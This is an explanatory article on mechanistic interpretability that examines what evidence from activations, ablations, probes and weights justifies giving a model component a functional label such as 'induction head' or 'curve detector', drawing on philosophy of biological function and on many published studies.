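# What evidence justifies giving a part of an AI model a functional label

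## What a functional label says about a part of a model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations, give many of the parts they find functional labels, which are names that describe what a part does. An "induction head" continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text, a "name-mover head" copies a person's name to the place where the model needs it, and a "refusal direction" controls whether a chat model refuses a request.

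The practice of giving parts of a model functional labels is older than today's language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers in the mid-2010s went through the neurons of earlier networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the labels to the "face cells" of early brain research, which scientists first offered as an answer to how the brain represents objects and later treated as one piece of a much larger question. Developers rely on these labels to monitor a model or edit its behaviour. If a part has functions its label leaves out, editing that part will damage those functions too.

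### The parts of a transformer and the ways to test them

Nearly all of the best-known labels belong to parts of transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then reads from this vector and adds to it, and the vector being updated at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information through it. Since each layer only adds, the stream at any point is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts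 the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head gives a weight to the current token and to every earlier one, takes information mainly from the positions with large weights, and adds it to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues point out that the choice of positions is separable from the content the head copies. The other main block in a layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It contains neurons, each of which computes a single number.

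A model's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also study directions. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of a layer's activations that researchers take to represent one concept or behaviour. A learned feature is a direction found by training a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder, to break the layer's activations on each input into a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Attention heads, neurons, directions and learned features are all components, meaning parts that a researcher can single out and change. A circuit is a set of components, together with the connections between them, that researchers think produces one behaviour.

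Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero, to its average, or to its value on unrelated inputs, while the rest of the model runs as usual. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". If patching in the activation from the same place in the same sentence about Italy changes the answer to "Rome", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two countries. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read information from the activations, such as the tense of a sentence, without changing the model.

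### Four claims under one name

Imagine that someone finds an attention head and calls it the "date head". The name could express any of these claims:

- Dates activate it. The head puts most of its attention on dates in the text.
- It writes dates. Its output raises the logits of years and months.
- It plays a part in one behaviour. When the model answers a question about when something happened, the head copies the year from the passage to the answer.
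- It is for dates in general. Wherever the model handles dates, this head does the work, and it does little else.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others. For example, a head's activity can be weak evidence of whether the model needs it for a task. *When Do Attention Circuits Form* (2026) followed attention heads through the training of three models with about one billion parameters each. Some heads lost the attention pattern researchers use to identify induction heads but remained necessary for induction, because they had switched to detecting that a token has occurred before, which is another step in the same circuit. Another necessary head had never shown the pattern, so researchers looking only at attention patterns would have missed it.

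A component can contain information that plays no part in what the model does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists overlooking this among the field's common errors, since a probe can decode a concept from activations that the model's computations do not depend on. Hu and colleagues cite a parallel in the brain, where the category of a seen object can be decoded from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise it. In language models, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) ranked attention heads by their causal effect on a task under patching and, separately, by how consistently they represented the task's concept. The top twenty heads in the two rankings had almost no members in common.

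Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, which means that changing it changes the model's behaviour, from its causal role, the particular operation it performs. Solid evidence of causal relevance does not establish the causal role. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) gives an example from a Qwen model answering questions of time arithmetic. Ablating one head damaged the answers, but moving that head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt did not make the model add. The patch had transferred broad information about the prompt rather than a specific operation, so "addition head" would be the wrong label even though the head affected the answers.

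### Function as role and function as purpose

To say that a component is *for* something is to give it a function, and philosophers of biology have disputed what "function" means for half a century. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argues that a part of a system has the function of doing F if it can do F and a good account of one of the system's capacities appeals to that fact. This definition does not depend on how the part came to be there. The heart, for example, functions as a pump relative to an account of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes.

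Larry Wright, writing in the same decade, tied function to history, arguing that to state a thing's function is to explain why it is there. Ruth Millikan also developed a historical theory. In the rough version given in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989), an item has the "proper function" F if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and exists because they did. A diseased heart that cannot pump therefore still has pumping as its function, whereas Cummins's definition requires the capacity to pump. Under Cummins's definition, clouds have the function of producing rain within the water cycle, even though they have no purpose. Millikan also accepts that if a molecule-for-molecule double of a person came together by accident, its heart would have no proper function, however well it pumped.

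Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, treats both accounts as legitimate answers to different questions, one about how a system works and the other about why its parts are there.

The label "name mover" asserts that a head plays a causal role. The usual evidence for such a label comes from experiments on a finished model, and every ablation and patch would give the same result if the same weights had arisen by chance. These experiments can therefore show that a head moves names, but not that training kept it for that reason. A claim about selection needs evidence from training. Some philosophers do extend the historical notion of function to trained models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) proposes that a weight configuration's function is its role in minimising the loss, the error measure that training reduces. *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* would make this extension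 easier, because it lets a trait acquire a function through differential retention within a population, without reproduction. Whether training counts as differential retention is debatable, since it adjusts one set of weights in small steps and does not obviously choose among rivals.

If a functional label asserts a causal role, it does so relative to a capacity and a range of conditions. In Millikan's example, an analyst could study a washing machine for its capacity to clean clothes or its capacity to rattle the dishes in the cupboard, but must first settle which inputs and surroundings to allow. "Name mover" is likewise short for something like "moves names in this model when it completes sentences of this type". Millikan also notes that parts cannot malfunction in Cummins's sense of function. So if a refusal direction stays inactive on a harmful request, the label is false of that input,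 and it would be misleading to call the direction faulty and the label sound.

Cummins argues that a functional analysis explains more when the capacities of the parts are simpler than the capacity of the whole and different in type from it. By that measure, "name mover" is a promising label, because copying a name is simpler than completing a sentence correctly. "Refusal direction" repeats the name of the behaviour it should help to explain. The label may identify a place where one can intervene on refusal, but it explains little about how the model comes to refuse.

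### Necessity, sufficiency, specificity and generality

Four criteria make these claims measurable. A component is necessary for a behaviour to the extent that removing the component impairs the behaviour. It is sufficient to the extent that it produces the behaviour when it is the only component kept or when it is inserted elsewhere. It is specific if changing it affects the named behaviour much more than other behaviours. The label is general if it holds for new prompts, ordinary text, related tasks and, if the claim extends to them, other models.

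Barez and colleagues express the first two as shares of the intact model's score:

necessity = 1 − (score with the component ablated ÷ full score)

sufficiency = score with everything else replaced ÷ full score

For specificity there is no settled formula. Barez and colleagues divide the effect on the target behaviour by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, subtract the average damage to a task from ablating other tasks' circuits from the damage done by ablating its own. A stricter version for a single component takes the worst case among the other tasks:

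specificity = damage to the target task − largest damage to any other task

Damage here is the share of a task's starting score that the ablation removes, so damage on the target task equals necessity. Generality has no separate formula, so researchers test it by measuring the other three again on material they didn't use to choose the label.

Take the imaginary date head again, with questions about dates as the target task and questions about capital cities as the control.

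| | Date questions (target) | Capital cities (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 90% | 80% |
| Head ablated | 45% | 44% |
| Head alone | 27% | not measured |
| Relative damage from ablation | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Removing the head halves the model's score on dates, so necessity is 1 − 45/90, or 0.5. Sufficiency is 27/90, or 0.3. The same ablation removes 0.45 of the score on capital cities, the control task, which leaves a specificity of 0.05. The head matters, but these results don't justify a task-specific name, though a researcher who had only the dates result might well publish one. The head might, for instance, carry information that the model needs to answer any question at all.

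The two higher numbers also need careful interpretation. Removing any component reduces a model's capacity somewhat, so Li and Subramani compare each ablation with a matched control, in which they ablate a random set of other components of the same number and type. If ablating a random head had lowered the date score to 81%, their version of necessity would be (81 − 45)/90, or 0.4. Ablation can also make a component look more or less important than it is, because the rest of the system reacts to the change. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region stopped the birds' song at once, while permanent lesions caused only a passing deficit. The sudden change had disrupted circuits downstream. Language models also show self-repair, in which later components compensate for the removed one and make it look less important than it was.

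A low necessity score does not refute a label about causal role. Cummins gives the example of the left kidney, whose function is to remove waste from the blood even though a person can normally do without it because the right one suffices. Similarly, an attention head can have a causal role even if a backup head can take over when it is removed.

Sufficiency scores for single heads are usually hard to interpret. An induction head, as Barez and colleagues explain, cannot work without an earlier head that marks each position with the token before it. The criterion therefore suits whole circuits better. Scores also need to be compared with guessing. If the date questions had four answer options, guessing would score 25%, so the 27% that the head scores alone would be barely above chance.

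An average necessity of 0.5 could mean that a head contributes a little to every date question, or that it is essential for one style of question and does nothing on the rest. Barez and colleagues suggest also reporting coverage, the fraction of inputs on which the intervention has a meaningful effect. A head with low coverage would need a narrower label.

Li and Subramani found a real result similar to the invented one, on a larger scale. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models of two to four billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks by estimated importance, and they defined the task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of the examples. For most tasks, ablating this circuit reduced performance far more than ablating a matched random set. But the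 circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. With one method of estimating importance, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, and with a second method by 5.4 points more.

The circuits also depended heavily on the method. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the first method gave circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. Some individual heads may still deserve specific names, since most of the components the tasks shared were MLP blocks. But in a case study of one Llama model, the few shared heads had general-purpose roles too.

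When Li and Subramani repeated the work with individual neurons, the circuits were much more specific to their tasks but much less consistent across examples. Under the first method, the recurring neurons made up a median of about 4% of each example's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and MLP blocks. Labeling the smaller components by task was therefore closer to justified, but most of those that mattered on one example of a task did not recur across the others.

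## Evidence from the inputs that activate a component

The simplest way to label a component is to find out what activates it. A researcher runs a large collection of texts through the model, records the component's activation on each one, and reads the texts that activated it most. If they all mention musical instruments, the researcher labels the component "musical instruments".

Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* course notes describe Network Dissection, a version of this method for image models. It finds the image areas where a neuron's activation is in its top 1% and measures how much they overlap with the areas where a separate model detects a given concept. The neuron is then named after a concept with high overlap.

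For an attention head, researchers look at which earlier tokens it attends to. With a probe, they instead start from a concept and search the activations for information about it. In all these cases, they observe the model without changing it.

### The strongest examples

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the examples that most strongly activate a component can suggest different labels on different texts. BERT, an early transformer from Google, represents a sentence in its final layer as 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. Among Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about what a song meant. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher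 who had only one of these collections would have found a clear label and seen no evidence against it.

To find out how common this was, they collected sets of ten sentences from four datasets: 25 sets that most activated a randomly chosen neuron, 33 that lay furthest along a random direction, and 29 drawn at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found one in 80% of the neuron sets but only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. However, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average across the datasets, and the random directions had patterns 82% of the time. A pattern among the top examples therefore did not show that the neuron was a special unit. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts a similar result for image models from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues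 found that single neurons were no easier to interpret than random combinations of them.

This is partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours that share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest Quora questions and the furthest sentences from novels come from different neighbourhoods. The annotators also added some noise. One found a pattern in 56% of the sets, while another averaged 1.6 patterns per set.

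Some neurons tracked the same words in all four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within any single dataset, 23% to 30% of the pairings of a neuron with a word passed this test, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four, which is far more than chance would produce across four datasets but less than a tenth of the share that passed in any one.

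Even on a single dataset, the strongest examples cannot reveal that a label is too broad, because they leave out the inputs on which the component stays inactive. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with an imaginary neuron that activates on pets. They treat a label as a prediction of activity and score it in three ways:

- recall = the share of activating inputs that fit the label
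- precision = the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron
- overlap = inputs that do both ÷ inputs that do either

Suppose the test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron activates on the first three.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
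| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a component responds to pets. Checking whether the inputs that activate it most strongly fit a label measures only recall, which is as high for "animal" as for "pet". Precision alone cannot distinguish "pet" from the narrower label "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods from the literature by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Most of the common methods failed at least one of these checks. Overlap, the correlation between label and activation, and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) passed.

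### Attention patterns

It is just as easy to label a head from its attention pattern. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model settle which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. In "marinated lamb" the first word shows that the lamb is food, and in "friendly lamb" that it is an animal. In the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million parameters, one head directed an average of 0.76 of the ambiguous noun's attention to the word that clarified it. This attention grew during training at about the time the model became better at telling the meanings apart, so "disambiguation head" would have been a natural name.

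They then inserted a filler phrase, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The head now attended mostly to the word just before "lamb", so it had largely been tracking position. A neighbouring head in the same layer kept attending to "friendly". But when the clue was a verb, as in "He swung the bat", an almost entirely different set of heads attended to it. In a larger Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, several heads passed both tests.

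Passing did not show that the larger model relied on those heads. Rivière and Trott disabled the weights that direct the heads' attention and compared the damage with that from disabling other heads in the same layers. In the small model, disabling the two candidate heads removed about 21 percentage points more of the original score than disabling the control heads did. In the larger model, the extra damage from disabling six robust heads was tiny on average and absent in the layer that performed best. So the heads whose pattern best fitted the label mattered least when disabled, perhaps because a model with sixteen times as many heads has others that do similar work. The experiments also do not show whether any of these heads is specific to ambiguous words, since a head might treat an unambiguous phrase such as "marinated pork" in the same way.

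### Probes and what they learn by themselves

A probe can find information spread over many neurons, which no list of top examples would show. But a probe is itself a trained model, so its accuracy can partly reflect its own learning. If the activations identify each word, a powerful enough probe can memorise which answer goes with which word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe could succeed only by memorising the tags. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

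A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations for each tag, reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and left accuracy on the real tags nearly unchanged. Dropout, the usual method of restraining probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

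Measuring selectivity also changed a conclusion about ELMo. Earlier studies had found that probes read parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represented them better. Hewitt and Liang found the same small gap in accuracy, but the linear probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Individual words are probably easier to identify in the first layer, which makes it easier for the probe to memorise their labels.

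The method assumes that the activations contain nothing that helps with random tags. This isn't quite true because the activations identify words, so control accuracy doesn't measure only what the probe does. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. Its 74.5% accuracy on the control task made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion.

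A control can test whether probes rely on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict whether patching in an activation from the model's written reasoning would succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the correct labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, so they were detecting more than position. The average margin was 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

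### Removing the information a probe finds

A selective probe still shows only that information is available. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the information by deleting it and measuring how well the model could still predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions the probe relied on from the final-layer activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

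Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly. In this version of the test the words were visible to the model, so the task was easy.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
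| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes detected phrase boundaries well, but deleting that information did not hurt the model's performance. Deleting coarse parts of speech lowered performance by about 32 points, while the random control lowered it by less than 5. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much performance fell when the property was deleted, although six is a small sample.

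The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than the fall to 7.1% suggests, because removing them took away nearly the whole space, and random removal did almost as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the words hidden, as they are during BERT's training, accuracy was the same after both removals. By their own standard, that gives no evidence that the model uses grammatical relations.

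The result for phrase boundaries also depended on whether the words were hidden. When they were, removing boundary information lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than the random controls did. A test on the final layer also doesn't rule out that the model uses this information in an earlier layer, which Elazar and colleagues suggest as an explanation. The method removes only linearly encoded information, so information encoded in another form could remain.

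### Descriptions written by another model

Reading examples by hand is too slow for models with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. For each neuron, GPT-4 read text that activated it, wrote a description, and then used that description to predict the neuron's activation on other text. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

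Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, which only about 0.6% of the neurons reached. For each description, they had another model list words that fitted it and write sentences containing them, then checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether these fitted the description. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. One neuron described as responding to days of the week did not activate in a sentence about Thursday but did in one about the Declaration of Independence.

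The descriptions were informative, with an F1 score of 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions assigned to random neurons. But within this top group, a higher GPT-4 score did not mean a better description, as the correlation between that score and F1 was −0.1.

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to how the score chose its text. It used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a fraction *p* of the text contains it, the chance of that is

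1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

If "2001" appeared in one excerpt out of a thousand, the test would miss the error about 99.5% of the time and give a perfect score to a description that is half wrong. Huang and colleagues also swapped neurons' activations between prompts and found no evidence that the neurons carried the described concepts to the model's answers.

Descriptions should also be compared with those from untrained models. Sparse autoencoders can produce features with plausible descriptions from transformers whose weights are still random, because text has a lot of structure before any network processes it, and a random network preserves some of that structure. In a related experiment by Hewitt and Liang, a linear probe predicted parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network fed with ELMo's word vectors, and with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer. A feature that tracks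 a recognisable topic may therefore not depend on anything the model learned.

### The 2026 dispute over neurons

Results like these helped shift researchers' attention away from individual neurons. Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and the usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to try to separate these concepts.

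In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this was largely a mistake. Cammarata had started the OpenAI project that wrote descriptions for GPT-2 XL. By its most generous measure, that project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The essay considers the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately and calls each a "neuron pole". It estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

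Much of the difference comes from what counts as one job. Cammarata argues that apparently unrelated inputs often share a history in which a neuron first learned one thing and then extended it. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". An observer who saw only the top examples at the end of training might call that neuron polysemantic. Cammarata describes the 90% as a rough figure that depends on such judgements and on how many of the weaker activations one examines. A "Titanic" neuron, for instance, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

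The essay similarly argues that the confusing neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, result from faults in the architecture. It reports that 99% to 100% of them became easy to interpret once the architecture was improved. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another early classifier, combinations of neurons gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons. Both results can be right, since AlexNet is also an old design.

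Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire published a more systematic study in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many separate groups of neurons. They grouped each neuron's activations by the role it played with the components before and after it. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in several ways:

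- **Detection.** Given only the description, a judge model predicted whether the neuron would activate in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. These predictions undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be undone.
- **Input synthesis.** From the description, the judge wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

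These results are better than those for the GPT-2 XL descriptions, but the three methods test different things. Detection against random text can miss that a description is too broad, the problem Huang and colleagues identified, because random text seldom contains the near misses that would reveal it. Input synthesis shows that text fitting the description can activate the neuron, but not what else does. Simulation is the strongest of the three because errors in the predicted activations can worsen the model's own predictions, which lowers the score. It covers only strong activations, a focus Tigges and colleagues defend by showing that the weak ones matter little. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert blocks raised its loss by only 2.9%.

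That figure may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, so explaining a single prediction could involve a great many neurons even if each had a clear label. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens before they reached those neurons. The group has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% estimate.

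The choice of text is as much of a problem here as it was for BERT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a description should be judged by how well it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and calls for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. Many of these inputs matter to safety researchers and may be rare in ordinary text. Bolukbasi's result does not transfer directly, because the "neurons" in that study were coordinates of BERT's output vector, whereas Goodfire studied units inside the MLP blocks. But a neuron with one clear function on ordinary text could have another on untested text.

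Activity can support a claim about when a component is active, on the kinds of text researchers have tested, but it cannot establish what the component does when active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both when a prompt concerns a password-cracking tool and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to have two unrelated functions, but in both cases it promotes the token "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention the name.

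## Evidence from the weights

A model's weights stay fixed after training and determine how a component will respond to any input, including inputs that no researcher has tried. A label based on the weights therefore depends less on the choice of test texts than one based on activations, which change with every input. BERT's neurons, for example, got a different label on each dataset when they were labeled from their activations.

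There are two things to read: what activates a component, and what it then adds. A neuron in a simple MLP computes the dot product of its input weights with the incoming vector, a sum that is large when the two point in similar directions. A function *f* turns most negative results into zero or nearly zero. The neuron then adds a multiple of its output weights to the residual stream:

activation = *f*(input weights · incoming vector)

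contribution = activation × output weights

To see how this affects the prediction, researchers compare the output weights with the vector that the model uses to compute a token's logit:

direct effect on the logit ≈ activation × (output weights · token's vector)

If the product in brackets is 0.5 for "Paris" and −0.2 for "Rome", an activation of 4 raises the logit of "Paris" by 2 and lowers that of "Rome" by 0.8. The formula leaves out a rescaling step before the logits and any indirect effect through later layers, which take in the neuron's output and may change it.

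### Curve detectors

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes the fullest early case for a functional label. It gives seven arguments for calling a family of neurons in the image model InceptionV1 "curve detectors". These neurons respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Because the label describes what a neuron detects, necessity and sufficiency partly concern the input, that is, whether the neuron needs a curve to activate and whether a curve is enough.

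1. Feature visualisation. The researchers adjusted an image to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, and the result was reliably a curve. Everything in the image was there because it raised the activation, so curves are sufficient to activate the neuron and do not merely accompany the real cause.
2. Dataset examples. Photographs that activated the neuron strongly reliably contained curves at the expected orientation, while moderate activations came from less perfect or tilted curves. This suggests that a curve is necessary for strong activation.
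3. Synthetic examples. The neuron responded to drawn curves near its own orientation on a range of backgrounds, which supports generality. It did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners, which supports specificity.
4. Joint tuning. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, its activation faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active. Each neuron is therefore specific to an orientation, and the label generalises across the family.
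5. Implementation. The input weights contain a recognisable method of detecting curves and no obvious second cause of activation. This supports specificity, and also generality, because the same weights apply to every image.
6. Use. The neurons that read from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and use the detectors as one would expect. This is evidence of the detectors' causal role in the model.
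7. Handwritten circuits. The researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, following their explanation, and its neurons behaved much like the originals. This tests whether the explanation is sufficient to produce a curve detector.

None of the seven arguments involves removing the neurons, so they don't show how much InceptionV1's image classification depends on those neurons. The first four are more careful versions of the activity evidence researchers collect for any neuron. The last three rely on the weights, and Olah and colleagues point out that these remain practical for complex features such as dog heads, for which synthetic images are much harder to make.

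A single connection illustrates the fifth argument. A curve detector receives input from a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position in the image. Activity at a position excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the strong positive weights lie along an arc shaped like the curve, so small pieces of curve along that arc together activate the later neuron strongly.

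This reading requires already knowing what the earlier neuron detects. If that neuron is polysemantic, its weights are much harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that nobody can examine separately. The grid also simplifies the model by combining two successive sets of weights and ignoring a nonlinear step between them.

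### Rebuilding the detector by hand

An arc in a grid of weights may be the mechanism, or only the most orderly part of it. To test their explanation of how a network detects curves, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, used a small program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers according to that explanation, without copying the trained values. The resulting curve neurons responded to synthetic curves much as those in the trained network did, across a range of radii and orientations.

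This is a strong test because the trained weights could not make up for gaps in the explanation. If the arcs had been incidental, or if detecting curves had depended on the many weights the researchers did not understand, the handwritten network should have failed. An ablation can succeed even when the researcher does not know how the component works.

The copy was not robust to colour and texture, so the explanation covered the geometry of curve detection but not everything the trained neurons do. Similar responses also don't prove that two networks use the same method. Here the trained weights are independent evidence of a shared method, because the researchers had read the method from those weights.

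Olah and colleagues concede that a curve detector might, in rare cases, activate for a different kind of image. They saw no sign of this in the weights, but they could not explain many of the smaller weights, and small weights can add up. A hundred equally active neurons with weights of 0.02 have the same combined influence as one such neuron with a weight of 2. The comparison with the handwritten network cannot rule out these rare cases, because it used only curves.

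One of the researchers later sorted more than 800 images by hand for a single curve detector. Strong activations reliably came from curves, but most activations were weak. When the images were weighted by activation, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. Many of the remaining images contained faint curves that the researcher had missed, so the true share is probably higher. Some other neurons do have rare second roles, such as "Tornado" for a "Colorado" neuron that Tigges and colleagues report in their Qwen model.

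The neurons also did only part of the model's curve detection. Olah and colleagues had described the family as covering all 360 degrees. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the family and that examining one neuron at a time had not revealed.

### Reading attention heads against the vocabulary

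In a language model, researchers can read a component's weights directly against the vocabulary. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, did this for every head in a model with a method they call MAPS. They multiply three matrices:

*M* = *E* × *W* × *U*

*E* contains the vector for each token, *W* is the part of the head that determines what it writes, and *U* converts the result into logits. Each row of *M* represents a token the head might read, and its entries show how strongly the head would promote each token in response. Researchers had already used such matrices to study particular heads, such as induction heads in two-layer models, and to compute a "copy score" for name-mover heads.

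To test a head for a relation such as country to capital, Elhelo and Geva take a list of pairs and calculate:

score = pairs whose second token is among the top *k* in the first token's row ÷ all pairs

For most relations *k* was 10, or 25 in Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. A head counted as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. That was a low bar, since a head in GPT-2 XL could pass with seven of the 43 capitals, but heads rarely passed by chance. When Elhelo and Geva replaced the weights with random ones of similar size, no heads passed in five of the six models. In the sixth, GPT-2 XL, five passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

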